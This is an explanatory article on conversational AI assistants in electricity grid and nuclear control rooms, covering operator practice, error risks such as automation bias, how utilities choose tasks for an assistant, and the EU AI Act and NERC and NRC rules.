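# Conversational AI assistants in energy control rooms: wrong answers, operator behaviour and oversight

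## Control rooms, their operators and conversational assistants

A conversational assistant for an energy control room uses a language model to answer an operator's typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. Operators are trained, and often licensed or certified, to monitor and control an electricity grid or a power plant from that room. Typical questions are about the wording of a procedure, the shared cause of a burst of alarms, or the result of a simulation. Utilities, grid operators and nuclear plants have begun to introduce such assistants. An operator who acts on a wrong answer can damage equipment, cut off customers or weaken a safety margin, so it matters how the assistant fits into work that already has its own checks.

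### A shift in a grid control room

*Inside NV Energy's Control Room* (2026), the trade union IBEW Local 1245's account of its members' work, describes the operators at a Nevada utility. Distribution operators manage the local network that supplies homes and hospitals, transmission operators manage the high-voltage lines between substations, and balancing operators keep generation matched to demand. All of them talk constantly to field crews, who work on or near equipment at 14,000 to 500,000 volts.

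People still make most control decisions. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a transmission control room where a small amount of automation adjusts generators and human operators do nearly everything else. Even a small or mid-sized transmission company collects thousands of measurements every few seconds. The operator watches them on screens, opens or closes some equipment remotely, and sends a crew to operate the rest by hand. American operators mostly come from line work, substations or naval reactors, and they rely on experience, written procedures and checklists.

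Alarms interrupt this monitoring. NYISO's *Conductors of the Electric Orchestra* (2018) describes a simulator exercise at the New York grid operator in which a line in the Hudson Valley trips, or disconnects. Jeff Mullen, the operator responsible for that region, identifies the alarm by its sound and then confirms that the event is real. He next turns to any actual overloads, worst first, and then to overloads that a further failure would cause. Alarms can also arrive in much larger numbers. Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, gives 1,000 alarms an hour as an example of the volume an assistant might help with.

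Much of the response is switching, which means opening and closing breakers and switches to reroute power or to isolate equipment so that a crew can work on it safely. Someone who mishears a number could energise a line that a worker is touching. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, part of the utility's switching manual, therefore has the system operator speak directly to the employee in charge of the switch, after they have confirmed each other's identity. They then use three-part communication, in which the sender gives the instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. *COM-002-4*, a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), sets out the same exchange for spoken operating instructions and allows the receiver to repeat the content in other words. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved that standard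 for the United States in *Communications Reliability Standards*.

### A shift in a nuclear control room

Nuclear control rooms follow similar practices, but more of them are written down. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety guide on the conduct of operations describes a shift supervisor in charge, commonly one or two reactor operators at the controls, and several field operators in the plant. A safety engineer or technical adviser monitors safety independently of them. At shift change, the incoming and outgoing operators walk along the panels together and read the logs and checklists. The outgoing team leaves only after the incoming team declares that it accepts the duty, and the handover should not happen while the plant is changing state.

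Operators follow procedures in the hours in between. In step-by-step procedures, the operator signs each step after performing it, and a second person independently checks the work at certain hold points. An operator who closes a valve remotely should check the valve indicator and also confirm that the flow has stopped. Before a change to the reactor's power, the supervisor gives explicit permission, and operators use peer checking, in which a colleague verifies an action as part of the task. Operators use three-part communication here too.

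The IAEA tells operators to treat every alarm as valid until other indications disprove it, whereas Mullen in New York begins by asking whether the event happened. Both approaches rely on a second reading from a different source. Nuclear operators also have a standing instruction to stop and seek advice when unsure. If there is no time to understand what is happening, they should put the plant into a known safe condition, and they may reduce power or shut the reactor down without fear of blame.

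### The N-1 rule

Grid operators spend much of their effort on failures that have not happened yet. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. In European Union law, this means that the elements still in operation after the loss must cope with the new situation without violating any operational security limit.

Suppose that two parallel lines supply a city and that each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). Each now carries 700 MW. Both stand at 70 per cent of their limit, and nothing looks wrong. If one line trips, however, the other has to carry

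700 MW + 700 MW = 1,400 MW,

which is 140 per cent of its limit. Its protective equipment would soon disconnect it, and the city would lose both lines. The grid in this example breaks the N-1 rule while every piece of equipment is working. To comply, the operator has to bring the combined flow down to 1,000 MW, or 500 MW on each line, for instance by raising generation near the city by 400 MW and lowering it by the same amount at the far end.

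Power can take more than one route through a real network, so mental arithmetic gives only an estimate. Anderson and colleagues work through a similar case on a synthetic training grid, where two lines are each loaded to about 70 per cent of capacity. By mental arithmetic, losing one would overload the other by 40 per cent, but the computer study gave 34.8 per cent. That figure came from a solver, a conventional program that computes results from equations, here those for power flows. In contingency analysis, the solver removes one element at a time, recalculates the flows and lists the violations. For a grid as large as western North America's, each run can include more than 9,000 cases. NERC's standards require an assessment at least every 30 minutes, and most utilities make one every five minutes.

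A solver's results can also be misleading. They depend on correct switch positions and equipment data, and the usual method assumes that the grid passes smoothly from the old state to the new one, which a large disturbance may prevent. The N-1 rule also takes no account of how probable each outage is, as Gjerde and Kjølle (2017) point out in *Electricity supply security*.

### How an assistant produces an answer

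A language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text and produces text by predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever its output is wrong. The trained model contains learned patterns and has no library to consult. The report also distinguishes the model from the system around it, which adds a chat window, filters and links to other software. An assistant is a system in this sense, and its links to other software determine where its answers come from.

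Take an operator who looks at the two lines above and asks: "If line 2 trips now, does line 1 stay within its limit?"

An assistant that relies only on its model's training can probably explain the N-1 rule well, because textbooks and standards discuss it at length. It has no access to a particular line's limit or present flow, so it produces any figure in its answer by predicting likely text.

With retrieval, a search program first finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model together with the question. The answer can then include the line's documented limit of 1,000 MW and name the procedure for an overload. Retrieval is attractive because there is so much to search. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,926 pages in NERC's standards alone, before any regional or company manuals. But the documents do not contain the present flow, and if the store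 holds last year's rating, the assistant will quote it. Nuclear plants already guard against outdated paper copies of procedures, and a document store needs the same control.

In a tool call, the model sends a structured request to another program. One request might fetch the two measured flows from a database, and another might have a solver recalculate the network without line 2. The model then reports the results in a sentence, for example that line 1 would carry about 1,400 MW, well over its limit. The assistant can also use a digital twin, a computer model that receives measurements from a real grid or plant, so that an operator can try an action without touching the equipment. Choi and colleagues designed eGridGPT, an assistant from a US national laboratory, to use a digital twin. The model drafts recommendations, the twin simulates them, a filter removes those that would cause serious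 disruption, and the operator chooses among the rest. Their published test covered only matching equipment names between two grid models, so it provides little evidence that the full sequence works. Kroposki shows a later design in which the assistant proposes an action, such as running the power-flow study again, and waits for a yes or no.

Tool calls give the answers closest to the actual state of the grid, but the model still chooses which program to run, enters the power line and the time, and words the result. An error in any of these steps can produce a wrong answer even when the program calculates correctly.

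If an assistant wrongly states that "Line 1 would carry 940 MW and stay within its limit", the sentence is as grammatical and easy to read as the correct one, because the model produces both by predicting text. Training on text rewards output that resembles good text. Choi and colleagues observe that generative models are trained to create "realistic-looking outputs" and call this inadequate for trustworthy use in power system operations. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed false information among the failings of current systems. Operators are used to judging a source partly by how it sounds. David Stone, a lead operator at NV Energy, slows the work down when someone in the field is stressed or overwhelmed. An assistant's even tone gives no warning of the kind a person's voice may carry, and a phrase such as "I am certain" is also predicted text.

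### How people use automated advice

Whether a wrong answer does harm depends on how the operator responds to it, and researchers who study people and automation have terms for these responses.

*Situation awareness* is the operator's understanding of what the system is doing now and what it will do next. Anderson and colleagues divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. In their example, the operator sees two lines loaded to near 70 per cent, understands that a third parallel line is out of service, and foresees that another line failure would cause an overload. An assistant that gives only a conclusion may leave the operator without the understanding needed to notice if that conclusion is wrong.

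*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and to discount evidence against it. For example, if an assistant reports that a breaker is open while the meter on the line still shows 200 MW flowing, an operator with this bias decides that the meter must be faulty.

The bias can produce two kinds of error. An *error of commission* means acting on wrong advice, as when the assistant names the wrong breaker for isolating a transformer and the operator orders a crew to open it. An *error of omission* means missing something because the system did not flag it. This happened in the blackout of 14 August 2003 in the United States and Canada, although the software at fault was an ordinary alarm system. At FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, operators received no new alarms after 14:14, and more than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect the alarm processor, according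 to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines went out of service after touching trees, without the operators knowing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The outage left 50 million people without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy among the causes. It also cites the company's lack of a procedure for keeping operators informed about the state of their monitoring tools. An assistant that condenses 1,000 alarms into five lines creates the same risk if it leaves out the one that matters, because operators may take the omission to mean that nothing is wrong.

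*Overreliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *underreliance* is rejecting correct advice. An operator who has had months of correct answers about line limits may stop opening the contingency display and so relay the first wrong one. A colleague who remembers two false warnings may dismiss a third that is true, leaving a real overload in place. Both are plausible in this profession. Anderson and colleagues describe operators as sceptical of new technology and demanding extreme consistency from their tools, which suggests underreliance at the start. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), researchers at the French grid operator RTE, worry that in the longer run persuasive recommendations could lead staff to rely too heavily on a system and gradually lose their expertise, with potentially catastrophic results when it fails. They base this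 warning on experience with earlier automation, not on measurements of operators using an assistant.

### Why a wrong answer matters more here

A control-room operator may have only minutes to catch a wrong answer from an assistant, whereas an office worker can usually reread the draft the next day, ask a colleague or send a correction. When a grid exceeds a limit whose violation could set off instability or cascading outages, North American operators must resolve the problem within 15 minutes, if necessary by cutting off customers' power. In that time they must also check any advice they receive, make phone calls and carry out the switching.

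Errors in a control room also have physical consequences. An overloaded line trips and its power moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload and trip too. A wrong switching order can put a crew next to live equipment. Established safeguards may not stop such an error. Three-part communication catches an instruction that the receiver has misheard, but if the operator took the wrong breaker number from an assistant, the crew will repeat that number accurately and the operator will confirm it. The operator has to catch the error earlier, by comparing the assistant's answer with a diagram, a measurement or a colleague's judgement.

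Operators are also responsible for the results of their decisions. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human partly because eGridGPT "is not legally accountable". Marot and colleagues likewise hold that operators remain ultimately responsible for managing the system, however much of the analysis an assistant has done.

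## Deciding which tasks to give the assistant

A utility limits the harm that an assistant's wrong answers can do by deciding what operators may use it for. An operator can usually look again after getting the wrong page of a manual, but may send a crew to live equipment after getting the wrong breaker number. The table lists the seven main kinds of task that utilities, laboratories and vendors have proposed, from the mildest consequence to the most serious.

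| Task | Benefit | Worst plausible error | Time to check | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Less searching through manuals and records | The operator follows an outdated procedure | Days at a desk, minutes during an event | Anyone who opens the document and reads its revision date |
| Summarising logs and outage notices | Less reading at shift change or before an approval | The summary omits a line that is already out, and a reviewer approves a second outage beside it | Usually hours | The reviewer, against the original entries |
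| Querying data | An answer without a database specialist | A real measurement from the wrong line or the wrong hour | Seconds to minutes | An operator with the same value on a display, or someone who can read the query |
| Grouping alarms | Fewer lines to read in a flood of alarms | The alarm that matters sits in a group nobody opens | Minutes | The operator, if the full list stays visible and short enough to read |
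| Running studies | More cases in less time | The study starts from an old state of the grid and shows no overload | Minutes in real time, days in planning | An engineer who checks the inputs |
| Recommending an action | Options sooner in an unfamiliar situation | The action moves the overload to another line | Often under 15 minutes | A second operator with a solver |
| Starting an action | Faster execution | Equipment moves before anyone has read the answer | None, unless the software waits for approval | Nobody, without an approval step |

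The order holds under ordinary conditions, but urgency can change it. An engineer who looks up an overload procedure for next month's training has time to notice that the procedure is outdated. An operator with 15 minutes to clear an overload may read only the passage on the screen. A utility should treat these as two tasks, even though the question and the software are the same.

Errors of omission also need more care than their place in the table suggests, because they are harder to spot than wrong figures. An operator can check a figure against a meter, but has to go back to the full log to find that a summary has left out an outage.

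### Document search at nuclear plants

The best-documented assistant at a nuclear plant does the first task in the table. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) announced an agreement to install Neutron Enterprise, a document-search tool from the startup Atomic Canyon, at Diablo Canyon, the last nuclear plant in California, which PG&E runs. The plant has millions of pages of records from more than 40 years, many converted from microfiche. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, told Utility Dive that an operational problem could require "hours or days of work" in these records before anyone started on a solution. Atomic Canyon first tried general language models on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public documents, but they handled the vocabulary poorly. It then trained its own search models, called FERMI, on about 53 million pages of these documents.

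PG&E expected searches that had taken hours to take seconds, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. Zawalick said in The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* that staff probably spend about 15,000 hours a year searching and that the tool would "shrink that time way down". That total, roughly the working year of seven or eight people, is the current search time, not the expected saving. When PG&E announced the project, Zawalick said that hard data on time saved would come only after staff had used the tool for a while.

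In spring 2025, PG&E let the first users search only public regulatory documents. It planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports, and summaries of them, in the third quarter of that year. Zawalick called the software a "copilot" and said it was not a "decision-maker". It ran on computers at the plant without a cloud connection, so that internal documents would not leave the site.

Most of the state lawmakers and county supervisors who spoke to The Markup approved of the tool in this limited form, but Dawn Addis, who represents the area in the state assembly, had unanswered questions about safety, oversight and jobs. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society accepted that a narrow search tool could save time but doubted that its use "would stop there". The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the press, made two fact-finding visits and reported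 no safety concerns.

Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, argues that using the assistant for search carries little risk because a worker whose search fails can go back to the old method. This argument works when a search finds nothing, because the worker notices the failure, but it is weaker when a search returns a plausible but outdated page or only three of four relevant records. Similarly, The Markup points out that a wrong summary leaves the original document intact, but this protects only workers who go on to read the original.

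Atomic Canyon's next product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), extended document search to the whole US nuclear industry. It launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. One part answers questions using regulatory guides and industry standards. Another finds reports of similar events at other plants and lets the user ask about them. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the first users. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the 94 US reactors received an offer that year to integrate AI into their operations, and most accepted.

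Both of NIVA's launch products search documents, and engineers and maintenance planners can use them far from the control room, so these numbers do not mean that most American reactor operators now consult an assistant at the controls. But Atomic Canyon's plans give Kneese's doubt some support. The company is developing a third assistant, for troubleshooting, and aimed to pilot it before the end of 2026. A tool that suggests why a pump has failed is closer to recommending an action than one that finds documents, and the safety committee's approval of document search at Diablo Canyon does not cover that use.

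### Outage requests in California

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages most of the state's grid, has taken an assistant further into grid operations. Owners of lines and power plants send CAISO a request when they want to take equipment out of service. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of its 2025 pilot, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan write that staff must verify every entry because even one error can have serious consequences. Market runs and reliability studies use the data in each request, so an incomplete entry can cause problems later in real-time operation.

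The pilot used Genie, an assistant from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). CAISO wanted it to detect anomalies in new requests, extract details such as the affected transmission paths, and recommend next steps based on procedures and similar past cases. Recommendations are near the bottom of the table, but the reviewer usually has until the next day to check them. CAISO left all final decisions to its operators.

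In July 2025, operators were testing four of Genie's components one at a time, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. One component compares the free-text notes in a request with CAISO's own dictionary of keywords and flags possible discrepancies. Another searches for similar past outages, and a third compiles a nightly report. CAISO chose review time as its first measure of success but still had to find out how long a review took without the assistant.

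By mid-2026 Genie was in daily use. The source for this is Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account by an OATI executive of a conference panel where Gopakumar Gopinathan spoke for CAISO. CAISO also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, and in that role it receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests a day. Review takes about 40 hours of staff time. If those hours cover only the new requests, each one gets

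40 × 60 minutes ÷ 700 ≈ 3.4 minutes.

Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

Khuhro reports how fast the analysis is, but not how many faulty requests Genie missed or how often reviewers overruled it. When the panel's audience asked how to test for missed events, the speakers recommended comparing results with established methods and validating each use separately, with people as a second line of defence. Reviewers can catch the faults Genie misses only if they still read the requests it has not flagged. They have little more than three minutes for each request, so they will be tempted to go straight to the flagged ones, and some of the time saved may then come from skipped checks. CAISO could find out by recording how long reviewers spend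 on unflagged requests.

### Data queries and alarms

Assistants that query grid data are mostly still demonstrations. ChatGrid turns a typed question into a database query, and the database supplies the answer. Industrial News' *ChatGrid to assist power grid operators with generative AI grid visualisation* describes a version that runs on synthesised data from a grid simulation. Its developer, Abhyankar, called it a work in progress and hoped operators' feedback would lead to a version they could safely use with real data. *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026) applies the same method to heatwaves and cold spells that threaten the grid. Its language model writes the query, which a specialist can inspect, and fixed routines draw charts from the results.

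This arrangement keeps the model from making up the data, but it does not guarantee the right query. On a panel that Khuhro describes, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory said that language models invent data categories and sometimes write in the wrong query language. Queries with these errors will often fail, and the operator will see an error message. A valid query for the wrong thing is more dangerous. Suppose an operator in California asks for the flow on a line at 14:00 in winter, but the database stores its times in Universal Time, which is eight hours ahead. A query for 14:00 returns a genuine measurement from 06:00 local time, before the day's demand has built up. The answer looks right unless it includes the time zone.

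The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for utilities, has applied the method to alarms. EPRI's *Topic 3 Control Room of the Future* describes an early prototype that queried made-up alarms through a knowledge graph, a database that stores devices and events as linked points. Its successor, aLLarMa, is a demonstration that anyone can try. EPRI (2026) shows it working on a single substation, where a user can ask for voltage alarms, alarms in a given hour, or "chattering" alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. EPRI keeps the alarm data separate from the language model and claims this eliminates hallucinations, or fabricated answers. The separation should prevent invented alarm records, but a query could still be wrong or an explanation misleading, because the model writes both.

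In 2026 EPRI added "basic suggested actions" to aLLarMa. If a utility had approved the tool for looking up alarms, the update would add a function listed several rows further down the table.

SEA-IT, an alarm tool from the laboratory that developed eGridGPT, also combines tasks whose consequences differ greatly. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes it as a dashboard, funded by the US Department of Energy, that uses a language model on local computers. In Kroposki's example, the operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The tool finds that measurements have stopped arriving from many substations and offers to restart the data link. It then reports overloaded lines and offers to repeat the power-flow study. Finally, it reports a falling frequency and offers to change generator output. The operator answers yes or no to each offer.

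Wrongly accepting the second offer wastes a little computing time, but wrongly accepting the third changes the real grid. The failed data link adds to the risk because the overloads and the falling frequency could result from missing measurements. An operator who has just approved two harmless steps may also approve the third with as little thought. A utility should therefore assess each offer as a separate task, even if the offers look similar on the screen.

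SEA-IT is still a demonstration. Choi lists obstacles to putting AI into control rooms, including extreme events that are missing from the training data, confidentiality agreements that keep grid data from developers, and uncertainty about how operator certification would apply to an AI system.

### Studies, recommendations and actions

EPRI is also experimenting with Raphson, an assistant that runs grid studies for planning engineers. The engineer describes the aim, and the software drafts a scope of work for approval before it sets up batches of simulations and writes a report. This step lets the engineer catch a misunderstanding before the simulations run. Planning engineers also have days to check the results, so the task carries less risk than the same study during an emergency.

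eGridGPT was designed to recommend actions to operators in real time. Choi and colleagues describe eleven steps from question to decision, including one where the operator adds a complication, such as a communications failure, and the digital twin simulates the options again. The software cannot carry out any of them itself. The name matching in their published test was a much easier task, which the language model did in about a minute and staff usually need several weeks to do. Engineers could check the result at leisure, and for one event the converted model closely reproduced the flows in the operational one. This is useful evidence for a planning tool, but not for advice in an emergency.

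The nearest example for the last row of the table is a test of automatic control, not of a conversational assistant. Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University adjusted the power of a research reactor remotely and automatically, a first for the United States. The test provides little evidence about whether a language model should start an action in response to a sentence. Lauderdale, who sells AI to nuclear plants, told The Markup that "there is no way in hell" he wanted AI running his plant "right now".

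### A procedure for choosing tasks

A utility can decide on each proposed task in four steps.

1. Describe the present workflow. Record who asks the question today, where they look, how long it takes, and which later step would catch a mistake.
2. Write down the worst wrong answer, in the words the operator would read. "Line 1 would stay within its limit" is more useful than "inaccurate results", because testers can later put that exact sentence in front of operators.
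3. Work out whether somebody can catch that answer in time. Name the person and the independent source they would use.
4. Compare the assistant with a plain search box, a fixed dashboard and a rule-based tool on the same questions.

The first step takes longer than a utility might expect. OATI spent the first months of the California pilot in sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff to trace their work, and Atomic Canyon's employees shadowed workers at Diablo Canyon for a few weeks. Both companies were looking for wasted effort. A utility should also look for checks that happen by accident. A reviewer who reads a whole request to find one keyword may also notice an impossible date, and that check is lost when software does the reading.

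For the third step, the utility can subtract the time needed to act from the time available. If an overload allows 15 minutes and the phone calls and switching take nine, the operator has six minutes to understand the situation, ask the assistant and check its answer, so a check that takes eight minutes could not be finished in time.

Vendors' figures are of limited use for the fourth step. Atomic Canyon says that FERMI's results are 40 per cent more accurate than those of "existing solutions", a term that could cover both modern search engines and much older tools. A utility should test its current tools on its own questions, after making easy improvements such as adding a list of synonyms.

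The utility can accept a task if a named person can catch the worst answer in time and the assistant does clearly better than the simpler tools. If either condition fails, the utility should refuse the task or narrow it until both hold.

### Accepted: finding procedures for a next-day outage request

Suppose a grid operator wants its assistant to find the procedures and past cases relevant to each next-day outage request. At present, a reviewer reads the request, searches several systems for documents and history, and then runs a study of the grid with the equipment out of service.

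The worst wrong answer is "No special procedure applies" when a procedure forbids the outage under review while a neighbouring line is out. If the reviewer believes it, the grid could start the next day unable to withstand another failure. But the reviewer has hours to catch the error, and the outage study still runs with the neighbouring line removed from the model. That study should show the overload even if nobody finds the procedure. When the assistant does find a document, the reviewer can open it and check its revision date in less than a minute.

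A plain search box may work as well as the assistant for finding documents. It finds exact names quickly and fails predictably, missing documents that use a different name for the same thing. For example, the lines between California and Oregon appear as "COI" in some documents and as "Path 66" in others. A list of synonyms would solve that problem, but the search would still miss a past outage that happened in similar circumstances and was described in entirely different words. The assistant may do better with such cases, and the utility can test this on a few hundred old requests for which it knows the relevant documents.

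If the assistant does better in that comparison, the utility can accept the task on two conditions. The study must run for every request, and the assistant may add documents to a request but may not mark a request as needing no review. The second condition limits the assistant to searching and prevents it from approving requests.

### Refused: condensing a live flood of alarms

The same company might want its assistant to reduce a flood of alarms to the five that matter. At present, the operator reads the alarm list, confirms the event on other displays and deals with actual overloads first. A shorter list would help because nobody can read alarms carefully at the rate Kroposki gives, 1,000 an hour or one every 3.6 seconds.

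Here the worst wrong answer is a tidy list of five alarms that omits the sixth, a failed transformer whose load is now overheating its neighbour. To catch the omission, the operator would have to compare the summary with the full list. In 15 minutes that list grows by 250 alarms. At five seconds for each, the comparison takes

250 × 5 seconds = 1,250 seconds, or about 21 minutes,

which is longer than the operator has for the whole response. A colleague could help, but in a large disturbance the colleague is busy with the same flood. The volume of alarms that makes the summary attractive also makes it impossible to check.

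A rule-based tool can provide part of the benefit with less risk. It can sort alarms by a fixed priority, combine repeated alarms from one device into a single line with a count, and leave everything else on the screen. Its rules also produce errors, but the same alarms always produce the same errors, so engineers can replay the alarms from past storms, find the errors and correct them before the next storm.

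The utility should therefore not let the assistant group alarms during live operation. It could still use the assistant for this the next day, when engineers reconstruct the event from the complete log and have time to notice what a summary left out.

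## Establishing which rules apply and who is responsible

The assistant's legal position also depends largely on its task. A tool that finds procedures carries few legal duties, while one that recommends switching operations may count as a safety component in Europe and as a protected computer system in North America. Regulators wrote most of the binding rules for grids and reactors without language models in mind, and most texts that deal with AI directly are non-binding guidance, with the European Union's AI Act as the main exception.

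### When the EU AI Act treats an assistant as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. In energy, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating the supply of electricity, gas or heating. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, classes a system as a safety component if its intended purpose is to keep people or property from harm or to make such harm less likely, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines its intended purpose. Under the amendment's preamble, systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience do not fulfil a safety function.

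The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the category narrowly. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. Software that only informs or supports people is excluded. An assessor should also consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. The user must also be a company that a member state has designated as a critical entity, so the same assistant could be high-risk at a national grid operator but not at a small local one.

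The draft's examples show how hard it is to decide whether an assistant is high-risk. In gas supply, a tool that predicts pipeline maintenance is not high-risk if the existing safety systems work independently of it. A patrol robot in a heating plant is not high-risk either if it can only detect faults. In electricity, the Commission classes a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. It excludes a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that the operator can switch loads, because the warning is only one of several precautions. It also excludes anomaly detection whose results a human operator checks. All three electricity systems give an operator information about the state of the grid, and a vendor could describe the same product in any of these ways.

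A utility cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding an approval button. The European Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. This fits poorly with the example that the draft excludes partly because an operator checks the results. Splitting the software does not avoid the category either, since the Commission assesses linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A harmless search module is therefore assessed as part of the larger system if its output feeds a module that recommends switching.

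The draft excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production from this category, though components in the electrical part of a nuclear plant could fall within it.

This interpretation is provisional. According to the chapter on general principles in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, before the amended definition took effect. Its test concerns damage that passes through the infrastructure, whereas the amended definition covers any danger to persons or property. The difference matters for an assistant that identifies which breakers to open before a crew touches a line, because a wrong answer could kill a worker without damaging the grid.

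### What the Act requires, and from when

The duties for high-risk energy systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities that use such systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

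An assistant may not keep the exemption for long. Vendors often replace language models, and they add functions, as EPRI did with suggested actions in its alarm tool. A utility that launches a search assistant in early 2027 and adds switching advice in 2028 should expect to meet the full requirements for the new version.

Whether or not an AI system is high-risk, its provider and the organisations that use it, which the Act calls deployers, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July, and companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

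For high-risk systems, Article 14 governs human oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page summarises it, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them during use. The article goes on to list what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision;
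- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it and bring it to a safe stop.

The second item is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider might claim to comply by putting a line such as "AI can make mistakes" under each answer. But the operator using the assistant may be handling a flood of alarms on a short-staffed night shift, and the provider controls neither the alarms nor the staffing.

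The utility does control them, and as a deployer it has its own duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary, deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, manage its input data and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also report risks and incidents, and tell affected workers and their representatives that the system is in use.

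A deployer, such as a utility, can become a provider if it builds its own high-risk assistant or gives a general tool a high-risk purpose. A company that connects a bought chatbot to its grid model and asks it for switching plans may therefore also take on the provider's design and documentation duties.

### North American grids

NERC's mandatory standards regulate the people and computers in a grid control room, whether or not the software uses AI. The personnel standard PER-003 requires companies to staff real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. The operations standard TOP-001 requires each transmission company to act, or instruct others to act, to keep its area reliable. An assistant that gives advice does not change this arrangement, because a certified person still makes the decision and issues the instruction. An assistant that issued instructions itself would raise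 the question of how certification would apply to an AI system, which Choi lists as unresolved.

The standards bind companies. If an operator follows wrong advice and the company breaks a standard, NERC directs its enforcement process at the company, which cannot pass the violation on to the software vendor.

Data protection rules affect even a modest assistant. The standards CIP-004 and CIP-011 require companies to control access to sensitive information about the computer systems that run the grid, and to protect it in storage, in transit and in use. This information includes security procedures, collections of network addresses and diagrams of how the control systems connect. A single device name is usually harmless, but the document store that an assistant searches brings thousands of such details together. A question typed into a cloud service also sends some of them to another company.

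Running the model on the utility's own computers removes that transfer. Global Transmission, a trade publication, reports that eGridGPT uses open-source models that run locally so that sensitive grid data never reaches external networks. PG&E made the same choice for document search at Diablo Canyon. The search program must still check each user's permissions within the company before it retrieves anything, so that the assistant does not, for example, quote a network diagram to a planning engineer who isn't allowed to open it.

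The assistant may also need protection. NERC's definition of a critical cyber asset includes equipment whose loss or misuse would harm grid reliability within 15 minutes. A tool that operators use to choose switching actions during an overload might meet that definition, because a wrong or manipulated answer could take effect within minutes, but a tool that finds procedures for next week's outage is very unlikely to. An assistant that did meet it would come under the rules for access, software changes and security patches that cover other control-room systems, and each model update would become a controlled change.

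NERC has published a non-binding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper notes the growing complexity of the power system, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, held a talk in March on AI in grid operations and ways to reduce its risks. A utility can use this material to prepare, but following it does not prove compliance with a standard.

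### US nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ties responsibility to individual licences more closely than NERC does. Under its rule 10 CFR 50.54, only licensed operators may manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. A licensed operator at the controls must also know about and consent to the operation of any other equipment that may affect the power. An assistant can find the procedure for a power change, but a licensed operator must make the change. The plant's owner remains responsible for safety under its own licence.

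A second rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers changes to the plant. The owner first checks whether a proposed change could adversely affect a safety-related function, or how people perform or control it, as described in the plant's safety report. If so, the owner evaluates the change against a set of criteria, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or equipment malfunction. A change that meets any of the criteria needs the NRC's approval in advance.

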